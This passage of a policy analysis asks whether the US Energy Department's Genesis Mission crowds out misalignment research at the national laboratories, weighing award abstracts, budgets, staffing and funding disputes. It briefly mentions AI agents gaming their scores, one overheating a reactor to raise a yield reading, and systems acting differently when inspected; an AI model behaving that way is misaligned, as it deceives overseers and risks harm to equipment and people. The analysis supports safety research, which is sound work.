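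Abstracts are more informative than titles. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Topical Funding Opportunity Awards*, the department's award search provides public abstracts and exact amounts once the department has made an award. But scientists write abstracts mainly to explain what they hope to discover, so an abstract might well omit work such as a month of red-teaming.

### How many misalignment projects could there be?

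A random sample of abstracts would put a limit on the number of misalignment projects. Suppose someone draws 60 of the 297 at random and finds none. If a share *p* of all projects were about misalignment, the chance of missing them all would be roughly (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

So the limit is about 5 percent, or about 15 projects. Dividing 3 by the number of abstracts, a quick approximation, gives the same percentage. If each project received a small award, 15 projects would cost about $7.5 million to $11 million.

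The formula treats each draw as independent, but a reader would not pick the same abstract twice. Allowing for this lowers the limit to 12 projects. To rule out three or more misalignment projects with the same confidence, the reader would have to read 187 abstracts without finding such a project.

The sample has to be random. The Department of Energy has published convenient summaries of the July projects supported by its biological and environmental research office. But sixty summaries about microbes, clouds and rivers would not give such a limit for the whole programme, because a study of deceptive agents would more naturally come under computing.

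The calculation also assumes that a reader can recognise a misalignment project from its abstract. If only half of these projects' abstracts mention misalignment, the limit doubles to about 10 percent, or 29 projects.

A more efficient search would start with the 40 or so projects that mention agents, along with those on security and autonomous laboratories. Misalignment research is most likely to be there, so finding none would be stronger evidence than finding none in 60 random abstracts, although it would not put a formal limit on how much the other projects contain. Asking the lead scientists whether they test for reward gaming would be better still, because it could reveal work that the abstracts omit.

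## Whether faster science crowds out misalignment research

Crowding out happens when one activity shrinks because another takes its money, staff, computing time or management attention. Applied to Genesis, the argument goes like this:

1. The laboratories were doing misalignment research, or would have started some.
2. Genesis takes resources that this research needs.
3. Genesis does not pay for such research itself.
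4. The laboratories therefore do less of it than they would have done without Genesis.

Genesis crowds out misalignment research if a laboratory does less of it than it would have done had Trump never signed the order. This can be true even of a laboratory that spent nothing on misalignment in 2024 and spends nothing now, if its scientists were about to start a study when Genesis took up their time. If nobody had a study in mind, the subject was neglected rather than crowded out, and slowing Genesis down would not produce a study, because somebody would still have to ask for it and pay for it.

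The award lists largely support the claim that Genesis doesn't fund misalignment research, since no project title on the main lists is about it. The claims about what the laboratories would have done otherwise, and about whose resources Genesis uses, need more support.

### Was there anything to displace?

Before Genesis, the laboratories had plans for trustworthy AI but little money to carry them out. In 2023 their scientists published a long report on AI for science, energy and security, organised around six uses of AI, including surrogate models, autonomous experiments and programming. Any of these would have involved some testing, but none focused on misalignment.

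The department's 2024 proposal, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), came closer, because safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of its four parts, along with data, computing and applications. The Manchin-Murkowski bill would have given it about $2.4 billion a year. If 1 percent of that had gone to misalignment research, the laboratories would have had about $24 million a year for it, several times what Genesis gives to all the projects mainly about assurance combined.

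Genesis could not have taken money from FASST, because Congress never provided FASST any. The FASST bill lapsed ten months before the Genesis order. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that supports Genesis with reservations, FASST never got past the planning stage.

Genesis may have displaced FASST, since Congress is unlikely to pay for two programmes that put AI to work in the same laboratories. A revived FASST would have come with a commitment to trustworthy AI that the Genesis order lacks. It is fair to criticise the administration for dropping that commitment, but the omission doesn't show that speed and misalignment research compete, since the administration could have kept the commitment and still moved quickly.

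The assurance work the laboratories funded before November 2025 was mostly on correctness, security and misuse. The one laboratory preprint that discusses agent alignment at length, by DeBardeleben of Los Alamos, appeared in 2026, after Genesis had begun.

The lack of earlier studies, however, is weak evidence of what the laboratories would have done next. Agents could not run experiments for days at a time until recently, so a laboratory had much less reason to study their aims in 2023 than it has now. A scientist who saw an agent game its score in 2026 might well have proposed a study through laboratory-directed research.

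The crowding-out argument is most plausible for laboratory-directed research funds, which IFP reports are the source of some Genesis money. If a laboratory's director encourages staff to propose projects that support Genesis, a study of deceptive agents could go unfunded even if no one cuts a budget or rejects a misalignment programme.

Still, most laboratories could pay for both faster science and misalignment research. The ten science laboratories put 2.8 percent of their costs into directed research in 2025, and the law allows 6 percent. Going up to the limit would have raised about $265 million more, but it would also have made the laboratories more expensive for every client, which is a good reason to stay below it. A $1 million study of misaligned agents would have required only a tiny increase in the percentage.

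### Whose money Genesis uses

There is much better evidence that Genesis competes with other science. By mid-2026 the department had announced $320 million in awards and a call for another $294 million. IFP says most of this comes from the department's regular annual budget or from laboratory-directed research. The 2025 law supplied $150 million for civilian work. Taking that away leaves

320 + 294 − 150 = $464 million,

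or 5.6 percent of the Office of Science's budget for 2026.

The office's contribution in any one year is smaller, because five other offices share the grant call and it draws on "prior and current fiscal year funds" (Stephenson 2026, *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*). Even so, a few percent matters when most of the budget is committed to buildings, machines and existing grants.

The Office of Science (SC) has also asked its advisers to plan for more of this. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026) lists their tasks, which include working out "how to prioritize SC resources" to speed up the use of AI. Another group of advisers has to consider how proposed research facilities would support Genesis.

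The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows how the office's main programmes have fared, here in millions of dollars:

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | 1,036 | 1,116 | 1,104 |
| Materials and chemistry | 2,588 | 2,528 | 2,146 |
| Biology and environment | 870 | 854 | 396 |
| Fusion | 790 | 806 | 755 |
| Particle physics and accelerators | 1,252 | 1,235 | 1,120 |
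| Nuclear physics | 826 | 866 | 791 |
| Other | 878 | 844 | 825 |
| Total | 8,240 | 8,250 | 7,139 |

Congress has so far kept the Office of Science's total budget steady. The administration asked for $7.09 billion for 2026, a 14 percent cut, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*, but Congress rejected the cut. Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* reports a 1.9 percent increase, to $8.4 billion. The difference is probably a supplement from the 2021 infrastructure law, which the department leaves out of its total.

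Congress seems likely to refuse again for 2027. The House bill would provide $8.53 billion (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). The administration also wanted to give the new AI and quantum office $1.2 billion that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). Both chambers rejected that too (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft from November would instead cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. The laboratories are running on 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

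A ceiling would limit how much funding Genesis could draw from other research. But if the overall budget stays flat, Genesis would still compete with that research for every dollar below the ceiling.

### The dispute over diverted funds

The sharpest accusation is that nuclear physics budgets would fall by about a third in 2026 because the department was redirecting money to Genesis. It comes from Almeida (2026), on the blog of a company that sells help with grants, which is a weak source for such a claim. Gil rejected reports of diversion in his November interview with Zhang. In March he had said that the department was "on track to exceed the historical trend in total funding obligated", according to AIP's *The Week of March 30, 2026* (2026).

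Gil and the physicists could both be right. Suppose a programme spends $70 million of its $100 million on continuing grants and has $30 million in grants up for renewal. If it puts that $30 million into a Genesis call, it still awards $100 million. A physicist whose grant has expired would call this diversion. An official could answer that the money still pays for physics, since Genesis includes challenges on particle accelerators and the basic laws of matter, and that the physicist was free to apply.

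Construction costs make it harder to tell how Genesis has affected grants. Nuclear physics received $41 million more in 2026, but Congress gave $45 million more to one new machine, the Electron-Ion Collider at Brookhaven, so the rest of the programme lost about $4 million. In March, the heads of all the science programmes complained that facilities take a growing share of their budgets, according to AIP. That would leave less money for grants even without Genesis.

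A loss of $4 million can't explain a cut of a third, though. Stephenson puts nuclear physics research at $210 million in 2026, so a cut of a third would be at least $70 million. If Almeida's figure is roughly right, the department must have moved most of the money within the programme, where the appropriations table would not show it. The 2027 request would cut nuclear physics research by $62 million, about 30 percent, while the House would cut it by about $10 million.

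The department could settle much of this question by publishing the source of each Genesis award's funding. House appropriators support the programme but have asked for more detail on its costs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

Some critics worry more about what the government considers worth funding than about particular grants. In *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*, Cho (2025) interviewed Robert Rosner, a physicist and former director of Argonne, who argues that both parties have accepted since the Second World War that the government should take the lead in maintaining science, and that favouring fashionable technologies threatens this understanding. A former senior manager at the Office of Science told Cho that the office was losing influence but doubted that much would change "on the ground".

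Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, says in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research and can't replace what other agencies do. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Genesis will last only if Congress increases research spending and writes the programme into law. He told Wilkinson that Genesis is "limited by funding". New money from Congress would ease the competition, but so far the administration has asked for less science funding overall.

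### From lost science to lost assurance

Any displacement of assurance research would show up in the budgets and people it depends on. Losing a neutrino experiment does not reduce misalignment research, because the physicists who run it were not going to study deceptive agents.

The advanced computing programme's budget is the most exposed. The programme funded the Oak Ridge roadmap on trustworthy autonomous laboratories and research on how an agent's mistakes spread through a workflow. Its budget rose 7.7 percent in 2026 and would fall only 1 percent under the 2027 request. But Zhang reports that the request would cut the programme's mathematics and computing research while spending more on AI partnerships and on testbeds for the American Science Cloud. Mathematicians who quantify uncertainty could lose grants to teams that build models.

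Biology could also lose some assurance work, because the request would more than halve funding for the biology programme, which paid for Oak Ridge's pennycress experiment. If Congress adopted these cuts, it would be reasonable to say the department had traded some assurance for speed. Most of the lost work would be on correctness, with little or no misalignment research.

Some of the people best suited to study misalignment also now work on Genesis. Franck Cappello of Argonne and Nathan Hodas of PNNL, for example, help lead ModCon teams. They still work on assurance, or close to it. Their Genesis work takes time away from misalignment research only if they would otherwise have done that research.

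Federal managers are even scarcer. In March the acting head of the Office of Science said that its staff was at its lowest level in about a decade, AIP reports. The Genesis call then brought in more than 5,000 applications. Gil told Axios that it was about two and a half times the size of the department's next largest call. If three reviewers spent four hours on each application, the reviews would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person. Outside experts do much of the reviewing, but managers have to find them, read their comments and choose which applications to fund. This leaves managers less time to write a new topic on misaligned agents.

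The strongest argument that faster science crowds out misalignment research is that it takes up the attention of the people in charge. Gil told a House hearing in December 2025 that the "one single failure mode" he saw was not moving fast enough, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Lawmakers had asked about the dangers of unbounded agents and of rivals copying the models. Gil promised to protect what the department was creating, then said success depended on the country's ability to "run faster".

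Gil also meets all 17 laboratory directors every week to discuss progress. A director who has to report something new each week will tend to favour work that moves quickly, and a search for rare deception may produce no results for months. But the meetings could also help misalignment research, because few research programmes have such direct contact between their leader and every laboratory. If Gil asked the directors each week what their AI agents had done wrong, they would soon start checking for misbehaviour.

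Computing time is probably the smallest constraint on misalignment research. Genesis is adding supercomputers, and a study of how often agents game their scores needs only a few hundred attempts. But the rejected $1.2 billion would have helped run the new machines, so existing budgets may now have to cover their operating costs.

Even if Genesis displaces no assurance research, its agents could end up less well tested, which would give critics good reason to worry. For example, if the laboratories double their assurance budget and do twice as much testing, but run ten times as many agents, each agent gets a fifth as much testing as before.

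### Could Genesis make the research cheaper?

The opposing argument is that Genesis builds things misalignment researchers would otherwise have to build themselves, such as ModCon's agent framework and test harness. The Department of Energy says outside teams can also contribute agents, models and tools.

Suppose a study of how agents treat a faulty sensor costs $400,000, including $300,000 to connect an agent to an instrument and record what the agent does. If Genesis provides the connection and recording, the study costs the laboratory $100,000. A laboratory with $1.2 million for misalignment research could then afford twelve studies instead of three. Even if Genesis took two thirds of that budget, the laboratory could still afford four. A laboratory with no budget for misalignment research still couldn't fund any.

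ModCon gives a reason for governments to do some of this work. In its policy on how researchers should credit it, the consortium says it pursues open research "that the commercial market is unlikely to supply", including "independent scientific evaluation", uncertainty quantification and assurance. The economic reasoning is sound, because a company that publishes a careful test of agents on X-ray instruments pays the full cost while its competitors share the benefit. The company also has little incentive to publish results that make its own model look bad.

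The argument is weaker for misalignment in general. Companies that build frontier models have commercial reasons to stop those models from deceiving customers, and they employ many of the researchers who know how to do it. They have much less reason to find out what an agent does during three months in charge of a particle accelerator, because very few of their customers own one. ModCon could study this as assurance research, but it hasn't said in its published plans that it will.

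The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, makes a case for acceleration that includes some benefits for assurance. Its *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* advises the department to work with the companies that build frontier models, and to let their general models use separate scientific models as tools. Engineers could then replace one part without retraining the whole system, and could test the scientific model by itself, which is much easier than testing a single model that does everything.

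FAI also wants the department to collect data on failed experiments. It estimates that scientists leave about 80 percent of null results unpublished, so models trained on the literature learn mostly from successes. If 50 of 100 attempts at a reaction worked, and scientists published all 50 successes but only 10 of the failures, a model would learn a success rate of 83 percent. Data on failures would make models more accurate and probably better at estimating how likely they are to be right.

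Neither proposal does much about misaligned aims. FAI's top priority for self-improving models is an autonomous laboratory in which a model plans and runs experiments, "assessing its own performance". An agent like the one that overheated its reactor to raise a yield reading would rate its own performance highly. FAI asks for no research on this problem.

Genesis may also train people who could later work on misalignment. In October the Department of Energy started a graduate fellowship that combines training in science and AI with research at the laboratories and at companies, according to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). A chemist who has built agents is well placed to notice one that is fooling a detector. But the same skills are valuable to the companies, and some fellows will presumably take jobs there.

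Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, expects AI to harm the training of researchers in the long term. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will hire fewer students and buy more computing. Output would rise at first, but later there would be too few experts left to recognise when the AI is wrong. Jeannot accepts that AI has promise for science and wants institutions to deal with this risk before they automate. A fellowship helps, but it would have to be large to make up for a general fall in hiring.

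### What evidence would settle it

ModCon asks everyone who uses Genesis resources to acknowledge them in publications, which provides a simple way to look for benefits to misalignment research. If papers on misalignment start to include that acknowledgement, researchers in that field are using the tools. HEPTABench already credits a Genesis award, but it scans for cheating only to keep its physics scores accurate. Another good sign would be tasks on ModCon's leaderboard that tempt an agent to cheat.

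The department approves every laboratory-directed research project, so it has a record of what each laboratory chose to study. If misalignment projects became rarer at laboratories with a lot of Genesis work and more common at the others, that would suggest crowding out, especially if the two groups had started from similar levels.

There may be too few misalignment papers for counting them to work. If the laboratories would have produced an average of two a year, and Genesis cut that to one, there would still be about a 26 percent chance of two or more in any given year. Detecting even a halving would therefore take many years of counts. Asking scientists whether they had planned a misalignment study, and what they did instead, would be quicker.

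### Are the laboratories the right place?

The laboratories have some experience that would transfer well to misalignment research. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the weapons laboratories spent decades vouching for warheads they could not set off. They relied on simulations, tests of individual parts and teams that checked one another's conclusions. Misalignment researchers also have to judge how a system will behave in conditions they can't safely reproduce. The comparison has limits because an AI system, unlike a warhead, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

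The national laboratories have secure buildings, supercomputers and real instruments for agents to operate. University groups can simulate a faulty sensor, but few could let an agent operate a working accelerator under supervision.

The national laboratories' weakest point is access to frontier models, which depends on the Commerce Department and AI companies. IFP notes that companies also tend to have more computing power, talent and money than federal research programs. A young researcher who is good at probing language models can usually earn more and study the models more closely at the company that built them.

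Dependence on the companies could be as much of a problem. Wilkinson says they have committed $2.5 billion to Genesis, mostly as computing and model access. That is more than five times the ceiling in the Senate's draft, though the value of these gifts depends heavily on how the companies price them. Gifts this large give a laboratory another reason to keep quiet about a partner's faults.

Some people doubt that the laboratories are suited to any risky research. In the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, an unnamed former employee says the laboratories have "overall lost their way" and reward people for advertising small results, though they still do some "fantastic projects". One anonymous opinion is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, misalignment research would suffer there, because the field is young, its methods are unsettled,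 and a careful study may find nothing.

DARPA and the Commerce Department also have a stronger claim than the national laboratories to much of this subject under the AI Action Plan. A general programme on why language models deceive people would fit better at those agencies, universities or AI companies.

IFP usefully suggests that Genesis as a whole concentrate on what only the federal government can do well, such as classified research. By that standard, the laboratories should study agents that run the laboratories' instruments and agents that work on weapons. DARPA could pay for such studies, but scientists would still have to do them at the laboratories, and outsiders could not repeat the classified ones. Three initial studies, each costing as much as a small Genesis grant, would cost at most $2.25 million in total, about half a percent of the Senate's proposed ceiling.
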